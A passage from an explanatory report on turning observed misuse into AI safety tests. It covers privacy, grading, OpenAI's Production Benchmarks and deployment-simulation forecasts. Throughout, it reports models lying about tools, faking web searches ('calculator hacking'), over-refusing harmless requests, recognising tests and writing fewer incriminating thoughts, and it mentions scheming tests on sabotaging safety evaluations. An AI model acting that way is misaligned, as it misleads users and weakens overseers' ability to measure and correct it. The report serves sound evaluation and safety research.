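A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Suppose 40 users asked for letters about changed bank details, and the developer wants to publish that number. Each user can change the count by at most one, so with ε = 0.5 the developer can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The published figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. Including any one user changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular user was among the 40 could be at most 62% sure after seeing the figure.

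The guarantee depends on what counts as one person. If the developer treats each account as a person, somebody with four accounts gets a weaker guarantee, because the factor can rise to e^2, or about 7.4, and the same observer could become 88% sure. Repeated publications also weaken the guarantee. If the developer published ten such counts about the same users, the total ε could reach 5, which is very weak protection.

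*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) adds differential privacy to a system inspired by Clio. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and when it selects common keywords. A model then writes each description from the keywords instead of the conversations. This gives a firmer guarantee than asking a model to leave out private details, but the descriptions are less specific.

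Differential privacy is meant to stop one person's data from having a noticeable effect, so it also hides misuse that only one person tried. If one user tried a new attack, noise with a typical size of 2 would swamp the count of 1. Better engineering would not solve this, because a test case that faithfully preserved the attacker's method would itself be a noticeable effect. Developers can use differential privacy to learn how common a type of misuse is, but not to pass on a single case.

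Synthetic rewriting is meant to keep more of the case. A model reads the original and writes a new conversation with the same structure but different people, companies and wording. The invoice fraud might become a fraud against a dental equipment supplier. Even with every name changed, the victim or the person who invented the plan may still recognise it if it is unusual. A careless rewrite can also copy a phrase or a figure from the original.

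The rewriting model may also soften the attack, because its training discourages harmful text. It may make a clumsy, misspelled request fluent, or state a purpose that the user deliberately left out. The next model could then pass the test because the rewritten request is easier to refuse.

A developer can combine the two methods by training a text generator with differential privacy and using it to write new conversations. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) found that differential privacy reduced leaks but made the text considerably less useful. It also found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions. No current method seems to provide both a faithful copy of a rare conversation and a strong privacy guarantee, so a developer that needs the exact wording has to limit who can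 see it.

### Material that is illegal to hold

Some material is illegal to possess, however carefully a developer stores it. The most important example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans images that customers upload and keeps any that may be CSAM for staff to review, even under zero retention. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the law requires the company to report such material. That duty does not allow the company to put the images in a test set.

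Testing whether an image model can produce illegal images is also legally dangerous, because a successful test creates one. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They can check whether the system refuses a written request before generating anything, and they can test separately whether the model can produce adult sexual images and whether it can produce pictures of children. They can also compare training images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM maintained by child protection organisations. Thiel (2023), at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used this kind of method to search LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images used to train image generators. Outside organisations with the legal authority to check the suspected images confirmed that more than 1,000 were CSAM.

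These methods are incomplete because refusal tests cannot show what a model would produce if someone removed its safeguards, and a model may combine abilities that look harmless separately.

The UK has moved to close part of this gap. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that developers could face prosecution for creating or possessing child sexual abuse images, even in a safety test. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers could then check a model before its release. Reports to the foundation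 of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

The bill has since become law, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. The exemption covers only testers whom ministers designate, and the sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) come into force at different times, so not every developer in Britain can now run these tests.

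The Act also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to make CSAM, according to the UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the section on these image generators in England and Wales as "Prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force. Before testing, a developer should get a designation and check that the exemption is in force.

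Written instructions for violence raise a milder version of the problem. British law makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but allows a defence of reasonable excuse. A developer with a documented safety purpose would probably have a good argument, though it would be making that argument after it had already collected the material.

### Who is missing from the sample

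Privacy rules also affect which misuse a developer can study. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their main experiments excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's own employees, and temporary chats. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety but does not use them to improve its models. The researchers also excluded conversations with attached files because their software could not yet process them. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

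Most of these exclusions are good for privacy, but they remove places where misuse is likely. A fraudster who automates messages to hundreds of victims would probably use the API. Someone writing malware may prefer a coding tool, and a person with something to hide has a reason to choose a temporary chat. If the group in the invoice case had uploaded a genuine invoice for the model to copy, excluding attachments would leave that invoice out.

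An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose 60% of conversations are available for study and contain one case of misuse per 10,000, while the excluded 40% contain five per 10,000. The true rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per 10,000, but the developer measures 1 per 10,000. Sampling more of the available conversations would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

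Flagged conversations have a different bias. At Anthropic, they can come from consumers who opted out of training, whom a sample limited to willing users would miss. But a classifier selects them, and it mostly finds what it was trained to detect. A developer can use both sources for test cases but should not pool them to estimate how common misuse is.

Public collections of chats do not solve this problem either. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that people who volunteer their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects. Collecting simple counts from the excluded traffic would be a better partial remedy. The signals OpenAI receives through Private Safety Processing already indicate the type of activity. If they showed far more fraud among API customers than in consumer chats, OpenAI could write more fraud tests for API use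 without reading any customer's conversations.

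## How does an observed case become a test?

After the bank's tip, the developer has four conversations from the invoice fraud and knows that one payment card links them. A test also needs a rule for judging responses, and every response in these conversations looked fine.

### Deciding what failed

None of the model's answers was clearly one it should have withheld. Honest merchants also change banks and have to tell their customers, so if the developer marks the polite letter as a failure, it will reward the next model for refusing an everyday business request. A better test would target the monitoring, which failed to connect four new accounts that shared a card.

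The developer could build a monitoring test and a conversation test from the same fraud. For the monitoring test, it would hide the four conversations and their account details among records from honest customers, then check whether the monitoring system flags the group. For the conversation test, it would merge the four requests into one conversation with one user, then check whether the model detects the fraud from the combined requests.

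The conversation test is cheaper and resembles the tests that developers report in their system cards. But it is partly fictional, because it combines requests that the fraudsters made separately. The next model could pass it while the original fraud still worked. The monitoring test is closer to what happened, but it needs payment and sign-up data, which the developer can't easily share with outside testers.

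The four original requests can still go into the test as separate harmless cases, because the model should help with each one.

### Replaying, rewriting or inventing a new story

The most faithful conversation test would replay exactly what the user typed. This works well for a single request. In a longer conversation, each later message responds to the model's previous answer, so if the new model refuses the second request, the user's real third message may no longer make sense. The developer can keep the old model's answers and have the new model write only the last one, as Williams and colleagues did. But then it looks as if the new model has been helping all along, which may make it more likely to continue. The test also can't show whether the new model would have stopped helping earlier.

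Replaying the four conversations suits the monitoring test, because their exact timing and wording matter and no model has to answer them again. Replay can't be used for the conversation test because the merged conversation never took place.

For that test, the developer has to rewrite the case, replacing the merchant, the bookkeeper and the bank account with invented ones that fit together. The choice of business can change how hard the test is. A builder expects large, irregular bills from a timber merchant, but the same invoice from a florist would look odd, which would make the test easier for a reason unrelated to the attack.

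None of the four accounts revealed who was behind it, so the merged conversation also needs a sign of fraud. Without one, a model can pass only by being suspicious of everyone. The writer might have the user mention early on that they buy from the merchant, then later ask for a letter in the merchant's name. This makes the test fair, but it also adds evidence that the original model never had.

The developer can check the finished case by running it on the model that the fraudsters used. If that model refuses, the rewrite has probably made the fraud too obvious. The developer can then weaken the clue, or remove one feature at a time to find out which ones the result depends on.

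The developer can also keep only the general pattern, in which someone poses as a supplier to redirect a payment, and write a new story around it, such as one about a school and its caterer. The story contains nobody's data, and it tests whether the next model recognises the fraud when the supplier is not a timber merchant. But the writer again has to guess how a fraudster would phrase things, which real cases were supposed to make unnecessary.

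Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 outlines how the company's multi-turn tests work. Policy experts describe a made-up user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. Because the simulated user can react to whatever the tested model says, the conversation still makes sense after a refusal. However, a Claude model playing a criminal may be more articulate than a real criminal, or give up sooner.

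Conversations in which no single message reveals the intent are difficult for all of these methods. For its tests on self-harm and violence, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Comparing the results helps to separate what the model can detect alone from what it can detect only with the added context. The invoice case would need something similar that also worked across accounts.

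### Writing the grading rule

For the merged conversation, the developer could fail the model if it writes a usable letter in the merchant's name after the user has revealed that they are only a customer. The model passes if it asks what authority the user has, or if it declines to write the letter but still explains how companies approve invoices. The rule has to specify when the model has enough information to recognise the misuse. Otherwise a grader might also penalise the invoice layout, which the model produced before there was any sign of misuse.

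Partial help is harder to judge. Suppose the model writes the letter but leaves the account number blank. A strict rule would count this as a failure, because a fraudster can add the number in seconds. Anthropic treats partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful in the influence-operations test it introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI checks whether the response breaks its safety policies, so the result would depend on what those policies say about impersonation.

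A strict grading rule finds more problems, but some of them are debatable. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, it gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single requests, the lowest rate of the five models compared. Most of the gap between it and Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely, as harm-reduction services do. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use, and says it grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure.

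A pass-or-fail rule also doesn't show how serious a failure is. The faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. In the invoice case, a vague letter and a letter tailored to a named bookkeeper would each count as one failure. The developer could record severity separately, though graders will probably disagree about it more often than about whether an answer fails.

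If the model can use tools, the rule also has to cover the actions it takes. OpenAI's agent tests for Astra grade the model's actions as well as its final message. A model that emailed the letter to eleven customers and then expressed doubts about it should still fail.

### Variants in other words and languages

A single conversation is a poor test because the model's response might depend on one phrase. The developer can write versions in which the user is blunt, chatty or barely literate, makes the requests in a different order, or calls the invoice a mock-up. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play.

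Translation adds more variants. Anthropic tests single requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. OpenAI had a language model translate the prompts for a multilingual test of expert knowledge (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). This is quick, but a translation model tends to correct mistakes in the original, and its wording may not match how businesses in another country announce new bank details. A native speaker who has dealt with real payments should check the result.

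Variants make a test look larger than it is. Anthropic's influence-operations test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, 160 in all, but conversations from the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases that such a set is worth with the formula

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of conversations, m is the number per scenario, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were 0.5, the 160 conversations would be worth 160 / 5.5, or about 29 independent ones. For a model that passes 80% of the time, the margin of error would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 15. The value of ρ here is invented, but a developer can estimate it from its own results. Twelve translations of the timber fraud are still mostly evidence about one fraud.

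### Adding harmless look-alikes

If a test contains only fraud, a model can score well by refusing every request that mentions a change of bank. Each harmful case therefore needs a harmless look-alike, ideally one that differs in a single important fact. In the invoice case, the user could be the merchant's own bookkeeper, with the rest of the conversation nearly unchanged. Another look-alike might be an accountant asking for a fake letter to use in staff training, but this is less clear-cut because a fraudster could tell the same story.

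The developer should score the two versions in each pair together. If 20 pairs are scored one case at a time, a model that refuses everything gets all 20 harmful cases right and a model that always helps gets all 20 harmless ones right, so both score 50%. Both score zero if the developer counts only the pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly.

Over-refusal matters a great deal here because honest requests are far more common than fraudulent ones. If one in 5,000 requests for a change-of-bank letter is fraudulent, a model that refuses 1% of honest requests will refuse about 50 of them for every fraudulent request it receives.

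Anthropic's harmless prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of the harmless prompts, slightly more than the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Most of the increase came from prompts about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulations. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts without a system prompt, but it refused 0.34% with the system prompt for Anthropic's consumer app. With that prompt, its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests also rose, to 99.53%.

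That looks like a very good trade-off, but a refusal rate of zero may also mean that the harmless prompts have become too easy. Harmless prompts that only cover the same topics are a weaker check than a look-alike for each harmful case, because a model could answer every general question about invoices and still refuse the honest bookkeeper. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refused fewer legitimate ones.

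### Checking the grader

Developers usually have another model grade the responses, because people can't read them all. Sometimes a program can grade them instead. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests for Opus 5, a program checks whether the attack reached its goal, such as encrypting the victim's files, but no program can reliably check whether a letter would fool a bookkeeper.

To validate a model grader, the developer has people label a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares their labels with the grader's. Overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose people label 200 responses and find 20 unsafe. The grader catches 14 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 safe ones. It agrees with the people 92.5% of the time, but a grader that called everything safe would agree 90% of the time, and this one still misses 30% of the unsafe responses.

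The developer can use these figures to correct the results:

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the catch rate is 70%. If the grader flags 11.5% of the old model's responses and 8% of the new model's, the corrected rates are 10% and about 4.6%. The new model's improvement is larger after the correction than before it.

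This correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, which may be wrong if the new model writes differently. It also depends on a small number of unsafe examples. With only 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 86%. Reviewers can get a better estimate by labelling extra responses that are likely to be unsafe.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check a grader that looked for factual errors, and they agreed with it on 75% of the claims. Staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. A developer should investigate disagreements rather than assume the human is right. In the invoice case, the best judge might be someone who handles payment fraud at a bank.

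Grader errors have affected published results. In a jailbreak test for GPT-5.2, OpenAI found that some apparent failures were "due to grader issues". ChatGPT agent scored 91% on a test of whether it asked the user before taking important actions, but OpenAI noted that many of the recorded failures were measurement errors. The agent's more thorough research also exposed possible flaws in the answer key for a test of factual knowledge. Answer keys and grading rules that work for today's model may be wrong for a better one, so developers need to recheck them with each new model.

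### Recording where the case came from

Each test case needs a record of its origin. For the invoice fraud, the record should include the date, the model version, and the source of the lead, which was a bank. It should also list every change, especially the merged conversations and the added clue, so that nobody later cites the case as evidence that a fraudster made all four requests in one chat.

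Access rules will differ between versions of a case. A few investigators may be allowed to open the original conversations until a fixed deletion date. Test staff need only the rewritten case, and an outside institute might get only the new stories. To honour deletion requests, the developer also needs a link from each case back to the original conversation. Someone could use that link to undo the de-identification, so the developer should keep it in a separate file that test staff cannot open.

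All variants of a case should carry the same case number so that the developer can keep them together when dividing material between training and testing. If the French version goes into training and the English version into the test, a good score may show only that the model was trained on the same case.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are the best-known published example of safety tests modelled on real conversations. OpenAI's 2024 system card for the o1 model included an earlier test, "Production Jailbreaks", made up of jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic. Production Benchmarks are broader and include conversations in which nobody used a jailbreak.

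It first appeared in July 2025 in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's standard set had become too easy to show small changes in safety, so OpenAI added a new set of conversations "representative of production data". Both sets cover several languages, but the new one consists largely of exchanges with many turns. The table shows ChatGPT agent's scores on both sets and the earlier o3 model's scores on the new set. A score of 1 means the grader found no unsafe answers.

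| Category | Standard set, ChatGPT agent | Production Benchmarks, ChatGPT agent | Production Benchmarks, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Violent crime | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Personal data | 0.988 to 0.996 | 0.932 | 0.925 |
| Threatening harassment | not listed | 0.803 | 0.672 |
| Extremism | not listed | 0.989 | 0.920 |

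One model already scored 1.000 in most categories of the standard set, so that set could hardly have shown any further improvement over it. On the new set, the two models' scores differ clearly in some categories, but hardly at all on personal data.

The scores are lower partly because OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", according to its GPT-5.1 card. OpenAI repeats this for Astra and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score of 0.826 on non-violent crime therefore doesn't mean that the model gives unsafe answers to 17% of such requests from ordinary users.

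Choosing hard cases can greatly change a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which every model passes 900, and a new model passes 60 of the other 100. It scores 96%. If the developer removes the 900 easy prompts, the same model scores 60%. For GPT-5.2's jailbreak test, OpenAI similarly removed examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely.

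A test made from past failures can also show an improvement that isn't real. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. It fails about 100 of them on the first run, and the developer turns those into a test. On a second run the same model would fail only about 10 of the 100, so it would score 90% without having changed. The developer can reduce this problem by running each prompt several times before selecting it.

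OpenAI reruns earlier models alongside the new one, which avoids comparing scores from different versions of the test. But if the cases came from an older model's weaknesses, that model is still at a disadvantage. In a separate jailbreak test for Astra, OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI does convert a score on hard prompts into an estimate for typical use in a different test, which looks for gender stereotypes in a model's answers. It introduced this test for o3 and o4-mini and repeated it for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI judges the prompts to be about ten times as challenging as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. It gives no such factor for the Production Benchmarks, and a single factor would probably not work across topics as different as extremism and personal data. Whether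 scores on selected hard prompts predict behaviour after release is a separate question.

The main measure has also changed. For GPT-5.1 it was "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. For Astra it is the safe-completion rate, which covers the model's actions as well as its responses. A model can pass either measure without refusing. In the invoice case, it could pass by explaining how customers should verify a change of bank details. It could also pass with a useless answer, which is why the separate measure of over-refusal matters.

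OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists publications newer than the September 2026 Astra card, including a card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra.

### How Anthropic updates its tests

Anthropic reported changes to a different part of its multi-turn tests in each of three system cards between June and September 2026. For Sonnet 5, it substantially rewrote the tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". It added election cases for Opus 5 and replaced its influence-operations tests for Fable 5.1.

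The new influence tests are closer to the awkward cases that investigators find. The earlier tests covered fake accounts, bot networks and campaigns disguised as grassroots movements. The new scenarios include inventing networks of citizens, adapting state propaganda for new audiences and profiling dissidents. Much of what the simulated user asks for looks like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing text, and the user reveals the deception gradually.

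In these tests, Fable 5.1 helped with the messaging for a social media campaign but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule or fill in the account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic's reviewers considered the messaging legitimate. So even with a strict rule on partial help, someone has to decide which parts of a plan are harmful. Across several subjects, the reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. A test that graded only the last answer could miss both problems.

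Updating a test makes it harder to compare models over time. Anthropic warned that earlier models' scores on the revised surveillance tests might differ from those it had published. It couldn't provide new scores for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US export-control directive. Anthropic handled the election cases better. It ran them internally during the previous couple of launches before reporting any results, which let it check that the test worked and gave it a chance to collect scores from older models while they were still available.

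Small samples are another limitation. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Both figures have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their system card.

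### What the companies leave out

Anthropic does not attribute any of its new test scenarios to a particular case, and the only reason it gives for the revisions is that threats are changing. One scenario, profiling dissidents, closely resembles the Chinese police work that the company uncovered in its investigations. But its experts may have drawn on real misuse, on news reports or on their own judgment.

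OpenAI says more explicitly that production data shaped its tests, but "representative of" could mean real conversations without the names, rewritten versions, or new conversations with similar features. Williams and colleagues describe the set as production prompts, which suggests something close to the originals. OpenAI does not explain how much it edited them or how many separate incidents they came from. A thousand conversations based on 20 incidents would be much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

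Neither company's account of these tests gives a catch rate or false-alarm rate for its safety graders. The 75% agreement that OpenAI published for GPT-5 concerns factual errors, and a grader that is good at checking facts may be poor at recognising fraud. Publishing the safety graders' error rates would help attackers very little and would let outsiders judge whether a two-point difference between models is meaningful.

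## Do tests drawn from real traffic predict behaviour after release?

Error rates on hard prompts don't represent average traffic, so OpenAI needs another way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. It now uses deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay users' past conversations. Williams and colleagues published the method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with how the models later behaved.

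### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave when it replaces GPT-5.2.

1. Staff take a random sample of recent messages to GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and remove the old reply and everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
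4. Staff add any new kind to their list and freeze the grader's instructions for each category. The share of replies that the grader marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders measure GPT-5.4's real traffic, and staff compare the two rates.

Freezing the graders keeps the comparison fair, because a grader that became stricter after the release would make the forecast look too low. But frozen graders can still be wrong. If one misses half of all bad replies both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

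The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover harmful replies, such as hate or help with crime, and nine cover misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the team made its forecasts without knowing the results. The team registered a first set of forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, but before looking at the data it would use to check them.

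### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the set of hard prompts described earlier, which covers nine of the harmful categories. Across three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts for seven (54%). Including smaller changes, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the hard prompts for 16.

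Extremism accounts for much of the simulation's lead over the hard prompts on large changes. Every model's failure rate on the hard extremism prompts was 0.0%, so those scores couldn't predict a rise or a fall, which caused three of the hard prompts' six misses. Without extremism, the simulation gets nine of 10 changes right and the hard prompts get seven. The simulation's successes on extremism are also fragile. It forecast 1.3 bad replies per 100,000 for all three new models, which is two or three replies in a sample of 200,000 conversations. The actual rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6.

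A developer also needs to know how common the misbehaviour will be. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in bad replies per 100,000. The "no change" column gives the rate measured for GPT-5.2.

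| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | No change | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | not covered |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | not covered |
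| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | not covered |

The simulation failed to beat the much cheaper method of assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that it would. They scored each forecast with a standard penalty for predicted probabilities. If the forecast rate is p and the grader later finds K bad replies among N, the penalty per reply is

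−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower penalty is better, and a forecast near zero is penalised heavily if the misbehaviour turns out to be common. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its largest advantage was on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would roughly triple. Its disadvantage on fabricated facts was almost exactly as large. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have nearly tied.

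One reason for this result is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a forecast that assumes the old model's rate won't change. The simulation is also consistently biased in some categories, while the old model's rate avoids this problem because it comes from real traffic. Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer in eight of 11. Among the others, it was closer in three of nine. But a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after the release, when it no longer needs a forecast.

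A developer could try to remove the bias by simulating the old model too, then applying the simulated percentage change to the old model's real rate. For harassment, this would give about 54 per 100,000, closer to the actual 63 than the original forecast of 37. For sexual content, it would give about 81, further from the actual 110 than the original forecast of 92. These two examples don't settle whether the correction helps, but testing it at the next release would take little extra work.

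It is also uncertain whether tests drawn from real traffic estimate rates better than hard prompts do. With the forecasts registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13, so the difference could easily have been chance. The improved simulation lowered it to 0.006. The team then corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this last figure as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

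### The calculator-hacking error

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. When OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about.

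The simulation did much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. The simulation also predicted a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated setting or from chance. The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it.

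Tools will remain difficult to simulate. Search results change, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased model delete files or send messages on live systems to test it. OpenAI instead has another model make up the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, this second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

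### Why hard prompts forecast rates badly

A test set built from earlier models' failures reveals little about how a new model handles other conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hard conversations make up one in 10,000 of all traffic. The old model fails 10% of them and 0.01% of ordinary conversations, or about 11 failures per 100,000 conversations. The new model fails 5% of the hard conversations and 0.02% of the ordinary ones. Its failure rate has halved on the hard conversations but nearly doubled across all traffic, to about 20.5 per 100,000.

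Something similar happened with non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the hard prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 failed 0.0%, but the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

To get a rate from the hard prompts, Williams and colleagues compared each category's results with the real rates for three earlier models. They fitted the line

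log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score. For non-violent wrongdoing this gave 0.7 per 100,000, about 16 times too low. Three models are very little data for estimating two unknowns, so the conversion might improve as OpenAI adds more releases. It can't do much for a category like extremism, in which every model passes every prompt.

Hard prompts are still useful for stress tests. If a model gives a would-be poisoner a working recipe, the developer needs to fix that weakness even if only one person a year would ask. A random sample of ordinary conversations would probably not contain that request, but a test writer can include it 50 times in different words. Hard prompts can also show whether a specific weakness is gone, which a drop in the average failure rate can't show.

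### Do models notice that they are in a simulation?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluation awareness can make forecasts less reliable. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figures ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

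Keeping a test private did not stop the model from recognising it. GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% of the cases in a set of questions and 99.5% of those in a coding test, both of which OpenAI had built for its own use. The model seemed to rely on the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

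But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed every case in SWE-bench, a public coding test, as a test, but its written reasoning on those cases never mentioned being in a test of its alignment. Such mentions appeared in 26.8% of cases in a group of tests for scheming. Nearly all of them came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and many of the other tests had none. The rate was 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the simulation.

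The comparison included no hard prompts from real traffic. OpenAI says its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. That seems plausible for conversations replayed word for word, but less certain for rewritten ones, which may read more like tests.

Newer models may find simulations easier to recognise. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. The original sessions came from several different models, so they aren't a clean baseline. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, which suggests that awareness doesn't explain the improvement. However, this check relies on the models'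 written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating thoughts.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in similar real situations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A bad score may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the test, so developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is.

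### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations. Williams and colleagues had newer models write a fresh final reply in 100,000 of these chats.

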